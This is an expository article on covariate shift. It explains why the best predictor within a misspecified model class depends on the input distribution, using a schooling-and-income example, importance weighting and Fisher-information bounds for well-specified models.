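# Covariate shift with a misspecified model class: why the best predictor depends on the input distribution

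## Covariate shift, model classes and the best predictor within a class

Under covariate shift, the inputs to a predictive model, or covariates, follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the way the output depends on them stays the same. How much this hurts predictions depends largely on the model class, which is the set of predictors that training can choose from. If the class contains the true relationship, one predictor is best for every input distribution, and ordinary training approaches it as data accumulate. If it does not, the best predictor in the class depends on which inputs are common, and more data from the training distribution will not change that.

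Suppose an analyst has records of workers' schooling and income in one town and wants to predict income from years of schooling in a second town, where people stay in school longer. Workers with the same schooling earn the same on average in both towns, and this average rises slowly over the early years of schooling and steeply over the later ones. The analyst fits a straight line, perhaps from habit or because the scatter of incomes hides the curve. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) uses education and income in much this way to show how a fitted line can mislead.

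### What changes and what stays the same

Write $x$ for the input (schooling) and $y$ for the output (income). Their joint distribution always factors as

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ gives how common each level of schooling is and $p(y\mid x)$ gives the spread of incomes among workers at that level. The town with the income records supplies the source distribution, $p_S$. The town where the analyst will use and judge the predictions supplies the target distribution, $p_T$.

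The strong form of the covariate shift assumption is that $p(x)$ differs between source and target while $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both. A weaker form requires only that the average output at each input, $f^*(x)=E[y\mid x]$, be the same. This function is called the regression function, and in our example it is the curve of mean income against schooling. The strong form implies the weak one but not the reverse, since incomes in the second town could vary more widely around the same averages. Sugiyama and Kawanabe (2012), in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, state the assumption in the strong form and then describe it as an unchanged target function, which is the weak form.

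The loss, the rule that scores a prediction against the outcome, determines which form an argument needs. For squared error, $(y-f(x))^2$, the weak form is enough to rank predictors, as the next derivation shows. Absolute error needs more, because its best prediction at a given $x$ is the median income, and two towns with equal averages can have different medians. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome, generally needs the whole of $p(y\mid x)$ to stay the same. With yes-or-no outcomes, the two forms are equivalent, because the average of a 0/1 variable is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

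Label shift and concept shift are related problems. Under label shift, the distribution of outputs changes but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same, as might happen if a survey recruited extra high earners. Under concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, as when employers begin to pay more for the same schooling.

How people are selected into a dataset often determines which of these cases an analyst faces. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a model that predicts tumour volume from a scan. Discarding scans because of poor image quality leaves the relation of volume to image intact, which produces covariate shift. Leaving out patients who received little contrast agent changes that relation, because the dose affects how a tumour of a given size looks. Similarly, in the schooling example,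 a survey that selects on schooling alone leaves the relation of income to schooling intact, but one that selects on anything else related to income may change it. Whether the covariate shift assumption holds for real income records is an empirical question.

### Risk, training and the model class

A predictor is a function $f$ that turns an input into a guess at the output. The model class, or hypothesis class, is the set $\mathcal F$ of predictors that training can choose from; for the analyst it is every line $a+bx$. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, and this depends on where the cases come from:

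$$R_T(f)=E_T[\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y)],$$

with $E_T$ for an average over the target distribution, and $R_S$ and $E_S$ likewise for the source. Nobody can compute a risk exactly, as that would take every possible case. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard recipe, replaces it with the average loss on the $n$ training examples, each counting equally, and picks the member of the class with the lowest average:

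$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Since the examples come from the source, this average approaches $R_S(f)$ as $n$ grows. Under mild conditions, $\hat f$ therefore approaches $f_S$, the best-in-class predictor for the source, but the analyst wants $f_T$, the best-in-class predictor for the target. The shortfall is usually measured by the excess risk, $R_T(\hat f)-R_T(f_T)$, which Feng and Tian (2024) also aim to bound in *Lecture 3*. An excess risk of zero means that no other line would do better in the second town, though the line may still predict badly there.

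For squared error, a class is well-specified if it contains $f^*$ and misspecified if it does not. For methods that fit a full probability model by maximum likelihood, the class must contain the true $p(y\mid x)$, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose mean income did rise linearly with education, but incomes varied more among the highly educated. The class of lines would contain $f^*$, but a normal model with a single variance for everyone would not contain the true conditional distribution. Its best-fitting variance would depend on the share of the town's workers who were highly educated.

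Analysts may keep a model class they know is wrong for several reasons. Sugiyama and Kawanabe take some misspecification for granted because prior knowledge is rarely good enough to specify the correct class, though they add that fitting a straight line to a wildly fluctuating function is not worth analysing. The interesting case is a class that is approximately right. Berk and colleagues list further reasons: a theory may prescribe the form, a transformation may spoil the natural meaning of the units, necessary variables may be missing, and an analyst who keeps revising the model until it fits will overfit and invalidate the significance tests.

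### Splitting the risk into noise and misfit

Under squared error the target risk splits into a part that no predictor can affect and a part that measures distance from $f^*$. Begin by adding and subtracting $f^*(x)$ inside the error:

$$y-f(x)=\big(y-f^*(x)\big)+\big(f^*(x)-f(x)\big).$$

Squaring gives two squares and a cross term, $2\,(y-f^*(x))(f^*(x)-f(x))$. Now fix $x$ and average over $y$. The factor $f^*(x)-f(x)$ is a constant once $x$ is fixed, and $y-f^*(x)$ averages to zero because $f^*(x)$ is the mean of $y$ at that $x$. The cross term vanishes at every $x$, and so

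$$R_T(f)=\underbrace{E_T\big[(y-f^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{E_T\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) express the key step by noting that the noise is orthogonal to every function of the inputs. They stress that this follows from the definitions. It needs no assumption about the shape of $f^*$ or about equal scatter at all levels of schooling.

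The noise term does not contain $f$, so the ranking of predictors would stay the same even if incomes were far more erratic in the second town. This is why the weak form of the assumption is enough here.

The misfit term is never negative, and it is zero when $f=f^*$, whatever the distribution of $x$. So $f^*$ is the best possible predictor in the source, the target and any other town with the same curve. If the class contains $f^*$, then $f^*$ is also the best predictor in the class in every such town.

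The analyst's lines do not contain $f^*$. Writing the misfit as a sum over inputs shows what happens then:

$$E_T\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big]=\int p_T(x)\,\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

Every line misses the curve at some levels of schooling, and $p_T(x)$ determines how much the error at each level counts toward the average. If most workers left school early, errors among graduates count for little, and the best line follows the shallow part of the curve. If most workers are graduates, the best line is steep. The curve is the same in both cases, but the average error that the best line minimizes is weighted differently.

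Berk and colleagues show how easily this can mislead an analyst. In their example, men and women in one industry share the same curved relation of income to education but differ in how much education they have. An analyst who fits a line to each group finds different slopes and will be tempted to conclude, wrongly, that employers reward men's and women's schooling differently. Lars Kai Hansen makes the same point more generally in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. When the inputs shift but the true function stays the same, the relation itself can appear to have changed to anyone using a simpler model.

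When a model class is misspecified, its best member can change with the input distribution, but it doesn't have to. For example, a class with only one member is nearly always misspecified, yet its best member is always the same. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) instead defines a model as misspecified if its best-fit parameters depend on the input distribution. For straight lines, the two definitions agree. If a town had workers at just two levels of schooling, the best line would pass through the curve at both. A line that was best for every such town would have to meet the curve everywhere, so the curve would be a line.

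### Two meanings of "optimal predictor"

In the literature on covariate shift, "optimal predictor" can mean either $f^*$, the best of all functions, or the best predictor within a class. The claim that covariate shift does not change the optimal predictor is true of $f^*$ but often false of the best predictor within a class. Some of the disagreement between papers comes from this ambiguity.

Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the same collection, argues that covariate shift has no implications for modelling itself. A model of $p(y\mid x)$ should give the same answer for a person whatever other people are like, just as one person's risk of lung cancer doesn't depend on a stranger's smoking habits. Storkey says that when weighting helps a linear model, the modeller has in effect replaced a global linear model with a local one, and the benefit is less computation. This is right about $f^*$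 but doesn't help an analyst who has decided to fit a line. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, accept that the shift matters for fitting parameters only under misspecification, but reply that a class rich enough to avoid the problem can have very high variance when data are limited. Choosing a class of sensible size then means comparing candidates, some of them misspecified, by their error on the target, which an unweighted average of the loss over source data estimates incorrectly.

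As the amount of source data grows, unweighted training converges to $f_S$, and its excess risk on the target converges to $R_T(f_S)-R_T(f_T)$, which does not depend on sample size. For lines, and for any class closed under addition and scaling, this limit equals $E_T[(f_S(x)-f_T(x))^2]$, the average squared difference between the two predictors over the target inputs.

### The density ratio and importance weighting

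The analyst can still aim at $f_T$ with records from the first town alone, given some knowledge of how common each level of schooling is in the second. The density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

is how many times more common an input is in the target than in the source. If workers with sixteen years of schooling make up 10% of the first town and 30% of the second, their ratio is 3. If those with ten years make up 40% and 10%, theirs is one quarter. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by its ratio, and it rests on an identity that holds for any fixed predictor and any loss under the strong form of the assumption:

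$$E_T[\mathrm{loss}]=\iint \mathrm{loss}\;p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dy\,dx=\iint \mathrm{loss}\;p(y\mid x)\,w(x)\,p_S(x)\,dy\,dx=E_S[w(x)\,\mathrm{loss}].$$

The proof is the substitution $p_T(x)=w(x)\,p_S(x)$. It works because $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both towns. Otherwise the weight would also have to include a ratio of conditional distributions, which the analyst cannot estimate without incomes from the second town. Under the weak form, with squared error, the weighted source risk can differ from the target risk only by an amount that is the same for every predictor, so both risks rank the predictors in the same order.

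So the weighted average

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),y_i)$$

is an unbiased estimate of target risk, and minimising it over the class leads towards $f_T$ instead of $f_S$. The ratio is usually unknown, but estimating it takes only inputs from the target, and a count of workers by schooling is much easier to get than their incomes. There is a price in variance, since, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out, a few very large ratios can dominate the sum.

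The identity also requires the source to cover the target, meaning that $p_S(x)$ must be positive wherever $p_T(x)$ is. If nobody in the first town has a doctorate, the ratio for people with doctorates divides by zero, and the weighted average omits their losses because there are no records to weight. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no reweighting can turn into a sample of the general population. A source broader than the target is harmless, because the examples outside the target get weight zero.

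A well-specified line would also hold for the doctorates, but that depends entirely on the assumption about the class. Shai Ben-David makes a sharper version of this complaint in the closing discussion of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. If source and target share no inputs, one fixed labelling rule can make every source label 1 and every target label 0. Covariate shift holds in that case, yet the source labels are no guide to the target. On this view, the covariate shift assumption has little content unless the form of the true relation is also restricted.

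The term "covariate shift" comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who later recalled coining it for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper analysed the problem for maximum likelihood. Survey statisticians already weighted their samples in a similar way, and Shimodaira regarded the main contribution as a criterion for choosing how strongly to weight. Later work most often cites the paper's large-sample results. They show that the best weight is the density ratio when the model is misspecified, and that when the model is correct it is best to weight every example equally, as in ordinary training.

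## A straight line fitted to a curve

The schooling example can be solved exactly if we choose formulas for the curve and the two towns. Let $x$ be schooling, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let mean income at each level be $f^*(x)=x^2$. In the first town, the source, every level of schooling is equally common, so $p_S(x)=1$. In the second, the target, $p_T(x)=2x$, which puts three quarters of the workers in the upper half of the range. The analyst fits a line $a+bx$ by least squares to unlimited records from the first town, so there is no sampling error.

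### The best line in each town

Noise in incomes does not affect which line is best, so the task is to minimise the average of $(x^2-a-bx)^2$. At the minimum the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero, which gives the normal equations:

$$E[x^2]=a+b\,E[x],\qquad E[x^3]=a\,E[x]+b\,E[x^2].$$

Subtracting $E[x]$ times the first equation from the second leaves

$$b=\frac{E[x^3]-E[x]\,E[x^2]}{E[x^2]-E[x]^2},\qquad a=E[x^2]-b\,E[x].$$

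The two towns share these equations but not the averages in them. In the first town, $E[x]$, $E[x^2]$ and $E[x^3]$ are $1/2$, $1/3$ and $1/4$. In the second they are $2/3$, $1/2$ and $2/5$. The slopes are therefore

$$b_S=\frac{1/4-1/6}{1/3-1/4}=1,\qquad b_T=\frac{2/5-1/3}{1/2-4/9}=\frac{6}{5},$$

and the best lines are

$$f_S(x)=x-\tfrac16,\qquad f_T(x)=1.2x-0.3.$$

In the second town the source line has an average squared error, on top of the noise, of

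$$\int_0^1 2x\,\big(x^2-x+\tfrac16\big)^2dx=\frac1{180}.$$

The same integral for the town's own best line is $1/300$, so the excess risk is the difference between the two integrals, $1/450$. The gap between the lines gives the same value. They differ by $0.2\,(x-2/3)$, and $2/3$ is the mean level of schooling in the target, so the average squared gap is $0.04$ times the variance of schooling there, $1/18$, which is $1/450$. The analyst already has unlimited source data, so collecting more cannot reduce the excess risk.

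This loss would be hard to notice. The source line's misfit is $1/180$ in both towns, because its error is symmetric about $x=1/2$ and the shift only moves weight from each level to its mirror image. Its mean prediction in the second town also equals the mean income there, $1/2$. An analyst who later checked the line against incomes from the second town would therefore find no deterioration. To see the loss, the analyst would have to fit a new line to the second town's data and compare the two.

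The excess risk of $1/450$ is also modest. The source line's misfit in the target is two thirds larger than the best line's, but it is still only a fifteenth of the variance of mean income there, and if individual incomes are very noisy, the excess may be too small to matter. The excess risk depends on the direction of the shift as well. If the analyst had fitted $1.2x-0.3$ in the second town and used it in the first, the excess risk would have been $1/225$, twice as much.

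### Targets concentrated at one end

The target density $2x$ belongs to the family $(k+1)x^k$, in which a larger $k$ puts more of the workers near the top of the range. For this family $E[x^j]=(k+1)/(k+j+1)$, and the normal equations give

$$b=\frac{2(k+2)}{k+4},\qquad a=-\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{(k+3)(k+4)}.$$

Setting $k=0$ gives the first town, and $k=1$ gives the second. As $k$ grows, the best line approaches $2x-1$, the tangent to the curve at $x=1$.

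| Target density | Best line for the target | Misfit of $x-1/6$ | Misfit of the best line | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $x-0.167$ | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0 |
| $2x$ | $1.2x-0.3$ | 0.0056 | 0.0033 | 0.0022 |
| $5x^4$ | $1.5x-0.536$ | 0.0079 | 0.0007 | 0.0072 |
| $11x^{10}$ | $1.714x-0.725$ | 0.0123 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| limit | $2x-1$ | 0.0278 | 0 | 0.0278 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. As the target narrows, a straight line can fit it more closely, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The source line does worse, because it was also fitted to levels of schooling that are now rare in the target. In the bottom rows, choosing a different line would remove almost all of the error. Buja and colleagues make a related point about model checking, which is that a misspecified model can look correct over a narrow range of inputs at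 realistic sample sizes.

A good fit on the source is little evidence of a good fit on other inputs. The line $x-1/6$ accounts for 15/16 of the variance of $x^2$ in the first town. In *The Truth about Linear Regression*, Shalizi (2024) simulates data in which $y$ is the square root of $x$ plus a little noise. With unlimited data, a line fitted to inputs spread evenly over 0 to 1 has a slope of about 0.8, while one fitted to inputs spread evenly over 2 to 3 has a slope of about 0.32. A single line fitted to all the samples together explains the largest share of variance, 96%, but Shalizi describes it as not a good approximation anywhere in particular.

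The slope of the best line can differ from the average steepness of the curve over the workers in a town. The steepness of $x^2$ is $2x$, which averages 1 in the first town, the same as the best slope. In the second town the average steepness is $4/3$, but the best slope is $1.2$. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that least squares approximates the height of the curve, and a line can do that well while summarising the curve's local changes badly.

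Adding $x^2$ to the class removes the dependence on the input distribution. For predictors of the form $a+bx+cx^2$, the coefficients $a=0$, $b=0$, $c=1$ solve the three normal equations whatever the averages are, because the error is then zero at every level of schooling. The solution is unique as long as at least three levels occur, and weighting the records doesn't change it. Zhang and colleagues, who study weights equal to the density ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1, note that a correct linear model has the same best coefficients for every power. With the misspecified line, each power gives a different best line. For example, weighting by the square root of $2x$ is equivalent to setting $k=1/2$ and gives a slope of $10/9$.

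### Why the best line moves

The normal equations have a geometric interpretation. Write $e(x)=f^*(x)-a-bx$ for the error of a line. The equations then become

$$E[e(x)]=0,\qquad E[x\,e(x)]=0.$$

Two functions are perpendicular if the average of their product over the input distribution is zero. The lines form a plane in the space of all functions of $x$, the curve $f^*$ is a point outside that plane, and the best line is the projection of $f^*$ onto the plane, which is the foot of the perpendicular from $f^*$. A covariate shift changes the averages, and therefore which functions are perpendicular, so the projection usually moves even though $f^*$ and the plane stay fixed. If $f^*$ were itself a line, it would be its own projection under any input distribution.

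The error of the best-fitting line can be uncorrelated with the input and still be completely determined by it. The textbook chapter *Conditional Expectation and Projection* uses the noiseless relation $y=x+x^2$, with $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best line is $x+1$, and its error, $x^2-1$, is uncorrelated with $x$. If the mean of $x$ moves to 1 and the variance stays the same, this error becomes correlated with $x$, and the best line becomes $3x$.

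The same argument covers any linear class, meaning all the combinations $\theta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\theta_m\phi_m(x)$ of some fixed features, of which the first is the constant 1. Let $f_S$ be the best member for the source and $e_S=f^*-f_S$ its error. Then $f_S$ is also best for the target exactly when

$$E_T[e_S(x)\,\phi_j(x)]=0\quad\text{for every feature }\phi_j.$$

For the constant feature, this requires the error to average zero on the target distribution. Given that, it also requires the error to be uncorrelated with each of the other features there.

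To see why, add some member $g$ of the class to $f_S$. The target misfit changes by

$$E_T[g(x)^2]-2E_T[e_S(x)\,g(x)].$$

If the condition holds, the second term is zero for every $g$, so no change can reduce the misfit. If it fails for some feature, let $g$ be a multiple of that feature, with the sign that makes the second term reduce the total. The first term shrinks with the square of the multiple and the second only in proportion to it, so a small enough multiple lowers the misfit.

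In the second town, the source line passes the test for the constant, since $E_T[e_S]=0$, but fails the test for schooling, since $E_T[x\,e_S]=1/90$. Dividing $1/90$ by the variance of schooling, $1/18$, gives the required increase in slope, $0.2$.

Importance weighting makes the error perpendicular to the features again. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) considers a researcher who wants the best polynomial for evenly spread inputs but can choose to sample some inputs more often than others. Under the sampling distribution, the error of that polynomial is generally not perpendicular to the features. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its sampling density makes it so. Because the target inputs are evenly spread, this weight equals the density ratio up to a constant factor.

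### Shifts that leave the best predictor unchanged

The line fitted to $x^2$ is still the best line after some shifts. Suppose schooling in the target is distributed symmetrically about $1/2$ with variance $v$. The best slope is still 1, and the best intercept is $v-1/4$. This equals the source intercept, $-1/6$, when $v=1/12$, and many distributions besides the uniform have that variance. One of them puts half the workers at $x=0.211$ and half at $x=0.789$, the two points where the source line crosses the curve. With any other variance, only the intercept changes, so the condition has to include the constant.

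With two inputs, a whole family of shifts can be harmless. Let

$$f^*(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+h(x_2),$$

where $h$ is curved, and let the class be $b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Mean income might rise in a straight line with years of experience, $x_1$, and along a curve with schooling, $x_2$. Suppose that the two inputs are independent in both towns and that only the distribution of experience differs. The source fit sets $b_1=a$ and approximates $h$ by its best line, so its error,

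$$e_S=h(x_2)-b_0-b_2x_2,$$

depends on schooling alone. The distribution of schooling is the same in the target, so there too the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with schooling. Independence takes care of experience, because $E_T[x_1e_S]=E_T[x_1]\,E_T[e_S]=0$. The class is misspecified and the inputs have shifted, perhaps a great deal, but the source line is still the best one available.

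The result depends on experience and schooling staying independent. If people in the target with very little or very much schooling tended to have the most experience, experience would be correlated with the curvature the line misses. The best coefficient on experience would then change, even if each input on its own kept the same distribution.

For a linear class under squared error, a covariate shift therefore matters when it changes how much weight falls on the regions where the class errs, and does so in a way that means another member of the class would fit the new distribution better. A small shift along an input that the class handles badly can do more harm than a large shift along an input that it handles correctly, which does none. The distance between the two input distributions is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases.

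Keeping the same coefficients under every possible shift is a much stronger property. *Models as Approximations II* proves that, for any method that solves equations like the normal equations, this property holds exactly when a single set of coefficients solves the equations at each input separately. For a line, this means zero error at every $x$.

In health data, Dockès and colleagues found the pattern one would expect from misspecification. They predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. They trained on 90,000 people and tested on 9,000, whose age distribution could differ. When they trained on younger people and tested on older ones, importance weighting improved a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. The cause is harder to isolate in real data than in the $x^2$ example. Gradient boosting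 also did worse when the ages differed, possibly because data on older people were scarce or because the relation between the inputs and smoking varied with age.

### Coefficients as properties of the input distribution

Statisticians have a standard argument for ignoring the input distribution. Under a model $p(y\mid x;\theta)$, the likelihood of the data contains the factor $p(x)$, which cancels when one compares two values of $\theta$. The inputs then carry no information about $\theta$ (they are ancillary), so the analyst may treat them as fixed. Berk and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the model is correct. If the model is wrong, $\theta$ can only describe a best approximation.

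Halbert White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) treated the fitted line as an approximation of this kind. Buja and colleagues credit the paper with the point that the best line changes with the input distribution, and with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the true relation is curved. These standard errors use each observation's squared residual instead of assuming equal noise everywhere. They measure uncertainty about the best line for the distribution that supplied the data, so a narrow interval around the source slope of 1 is no evidence about the target slope of $1.2$.

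Two years later, White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked the same question about likelihood methods: if the model is wrong, does the estimate converge to anything, and does the limit mean anything? White credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first studying the convergence, and gave the limit an interpretation from information theory. With inputs and outputs, the estimate converges to the $\theta$ that minimises

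$$\int p_S(x)\left[\int p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\,dy\right]dx.$$

The inner integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's distribution of outcomes at $x$ approximates the true one. The outer integral averages this divergence over the source inputs, as least squares averages the squared misfit. For a normal model with a known, constant variance, the same line minimizes both criteria.

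*Models as Approximations*, the two-part work by Buja and colleagues, starts from this dependence. It defines a regression coefficient as a quantity computed from the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, without assuming that a model is true. It also extends the earlier result for straight lines to least squares with any number of inputs, proving that the coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if the regression function is nonlinear.

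Buja and colleagues suggest that some of the heterogeneity between studies in meta-analyses comes from fitting the same misspecified model to populations with different input distributions. With one input, a plot would reveal the cause, but with many it may be practically impossible to diagnose, especially if the studies report only separate summaries of each input.

A change in slope can also come from an omitted input, even when every relation is linear. Shalizi simulates an outcome that is the sum of two inputs, $x$ and $z$, plus a little noise, and changes the correlation between the inputs from $0.1$ to $-0.1$. In samples of 100, the slope of a regression on $x$ alone falls from 1.2 to 0.79. This is a concept shift for an analyst who sees only $x$, because the average outcome at each $x$ has changed. If the analyst records both inputs, it is a covariate shift with a well-specified class,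 and the fitted coefficients stay close to 1.

The theory also implies that fitted lines vary from sample to sample even without noise. Each sample has its own distribution of inputs and therefore its own best line, so two sets of points lying exactly on $x^2$ will generally give different slopes. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng observe that an analyst with a nonlinear regression function therefore first has to define what the slope is meant to estimate. The usual choice is the best line for the population, but the analyst could instead choose the best line for the sampled inputs.

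Authors differ on whether the dependence is a fault. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* calls it a defect of linear projection because it can make one relation look like two. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* objects that the phrase "best linear approximation" doesn't state the weights that define "best", and prefers an interpretation that does. Both criticisms matter to someone who wants the slope to explain how income responds to schooling. But the dependence is useful for prediction in a known target population, because a line adapted to the workers in that population predicts their incomes better than one that isn't.

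This dependence also provides a test for misspecification that needs no data from the target. If a line is well-specified, reweighting the records by any function of the inputs leaves the best coefficients unchanged, so a difference between two weighted fits that is too large to attribute to chance is evidence of misspecification. White proposed such a test for least squares in 1980. *Models as Approximations II* extends it by sliding a bell-shaped weight along one input and plotting the coefficient at each position, though a flat plot does not prove the model correct. In an example using counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the ordinary regression gave a coefficient on the percentage of minority residents that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the sliding weights, the coefficient was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was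 high, so the ordinary regression had combined opposite local trends.

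## Linear and logistic regression when the model is correct

Suppose mean income does rise in a straight line with schooling. The class of lines is then well-specified, and unweighted training on the first town's records leaves only sampling error. That error may still be larger in the second town, because the estimated line can be less precise at the levels of schooling common there.

### The true parameter is best at every input

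For squared error, the split into noise and misfit already showed that $f^*$ is the best prediction at each level of schooling separately. Log loss has the same property when the model contains the true conditional distribution. Take logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and suppose that 70% of workers with a certain amount of schooling own their home. A model that gives these workers a probability $r$ of owning has an expected log loss of

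$$-0.7\log r-0.3\log(1-r).$$

This is 0.611 at $r=0.7$, 0.693 at $r=0.5$ and 0.765 at $r=0.9$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is exactly at $r=0.7$. The number of such workers in a town does not affect the calculation.

Feng and Tian give the general argument. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter, so that $p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x;\theta^*)$. At any fixed $x$, the expected log loss of another parameter $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

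$$E\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x;\theta^*)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\,\Big|\,x\right]\ge 0.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two conditional distributions, which is never negative. Since $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected loss at every input, it also has the lowest average loss over any input distribution. White's limit depended on $p_S$ only because a misspecified model has to trade errors at some inputs against errors at others.

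This shows that $\theta^*$ is a best parameter for the source, but there may be others. If everyone in the first town had twelve years of schooling, every line through the mean income at twelve years would do equally well there, but the lines would give different predictions at other levels of schooling. Feng and Tian therefore also require the source risk to curve upwards as the parameter moves away from $\theta^*$.

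### Fisher information and the cost of a shift

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. It is high when the expected log loss rises steeply as the parameter moves away from its true value, because a modest sample is then enough to rule out wrong values. The steepness of the loss under the target distribution determines how much extra loss a given error in the parameter causes there.

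In symbols, the Fisher information is the average second derivative of the log loss at the true parameter:

$$I_S=E_S\big[\nabla^2_\theta\,(-\log p(y\mid x;\theta^*))\big],$$

and $I_T$ is the same average over the target. With $d$ parameters, both are $d\times d$ matrices. They differ only because the average runs over different inputs.

With a single parameter, a short calculation shows how the two combine. For a large source sample, the squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate, $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$, averages about $1/(nI_S)$. Near $\theta^*$, the excess risk on the target is about $\tfrac12 I_T(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$. This expression has no term proportional to $\hat\theta-\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ minimises the target risk too, and that is where the argument uses the correctness of the model. Multiplying the two gives an average excess risk of about $I_T/(2nI_S)$. With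 $d$ parameters, the ratio becomes a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{2n}.$$

Without a shift, the trace equals $d$. A shift raises it if the target depends heavily on parameters that the source inputs carry little information about.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this large-sample approximation into a guarantee for finite samples. Once $n$ passes a threshold, unweighted maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

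$$R_T(\hat\theta)-R_T(\theta^*)\le c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The estimate uses no target data of any kind.

They also proved that no other method can do much better. For any method of estimating the parameter from the $n$ source examples, and any small ball of candidate parameters, if $n is large enough, the ball contains a value that, if true, makes the method's expected excess risk at least about $\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})/(50n)$. The result is stated for a ball rather than a single parameter because a method that always returns the same answer has zero excess risk when that answer is true. The two input distributions are fixed in advance, so the result also covers methods designed with full knowledge of the target input distribution, such as importance weighting. The upper and lower bounds agree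 up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

Shimodaira's earlier result in favour of equal weights held only in the limit of large samples and only in comparison with other weighted likelihoods. The newer result removes both restrictions and does not require the density ratio to be bounded. The same paper's corresponding bound for weighted likelihood does require a bounded ratio, and it is never smaller than the bound for equal weights when the model is correct.

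### A Gaussian example

Linear regression with Gaussian inputs shows what the trace measures. In Ge and colleagues' example, the outcome is $x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise with variance 1, and the model has no intercept. In the source distribution, the $d$ inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target distribution, their means form a vector $\alpha$, and each has variance $\sigma^2$.

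For this model the Fisher information is the average of $xx^\top$. That makes $I_S$ the identity matrix and $I_T=\alpha\alpha^\top+\sigma^2 I$, so

$$\mathrm{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})=\|\alpha\|^2+\sigma^2d.$$

The same answer follows from the prediction errors. After training on a large source sample, the error in each coefficient has variance of about $1/n$, and these errors are nearly uncorrelated. The error in the prediction at $x$ therefore has variance of about $\|x\|^2/n$, which grows with the distance of $x$ from the centre of the source. Averaging $\|x\|^2$ over the target gives the trace.

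Let $d=10$ and $\sigma=1$, and let the mean shift have length 5. The trace is then $25+10=35$, compared with 10 without the shift. With 1,000 source examples, the excess risk (the average squared prediction error beyond the noise) is about 0.035 on the target and 0.010 on the source. The analyst would need about 3,500 source examples to predict as accurately on the target as 1,000 allow on the source. The predictions are unbiased on both, so more source data can bring the excess risk as close to zero as the analyst likes, which was impossible when fitting a line to a curve.

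The density ratio makes the problem look far worse than it is. It is $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000, at the centre of the target distribution, and it is unbounded. Importance weighting would let a few extreme examples dominate the fit in order to remove a bias that doesn't exist here.

A shift can also make prediction easier. If the means stay at zero and $\sigma$ falls to one half, the trace drops to 2.5, and a quarter of the data is enough. The target inputs then lie closer to the origin, where errors in the coefficients matter less.

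For the schooling example, with an intercept and equal noise at every level, the trace is

$$1+\frac{E_T[(x-m_S)^2]}{v_S},$$

where $m_S$ and $v_S$ are the mean and variance of schooling in the first town. With schooling spread evenly over 0 to 1, they are $1/2$ and $1/12$. If the second town has density $2x$, the average squared distance from $1/2$ is also $1/12$, so the trace is 2, the same as without a shift. If mean income is a straight line, moving to this town therefore costs nothing, even though the same move caused a permanent loss of $1/450$ when the line had to approximate $x^2$.

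### Logistic regression and the conditions of the theorem

In logistic regression, the information an input provides about the coefficients also depends on the outcome probability $p$ at that input. It is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Examples with nearly certain outcomes therefore help little in estimating the coefficients.

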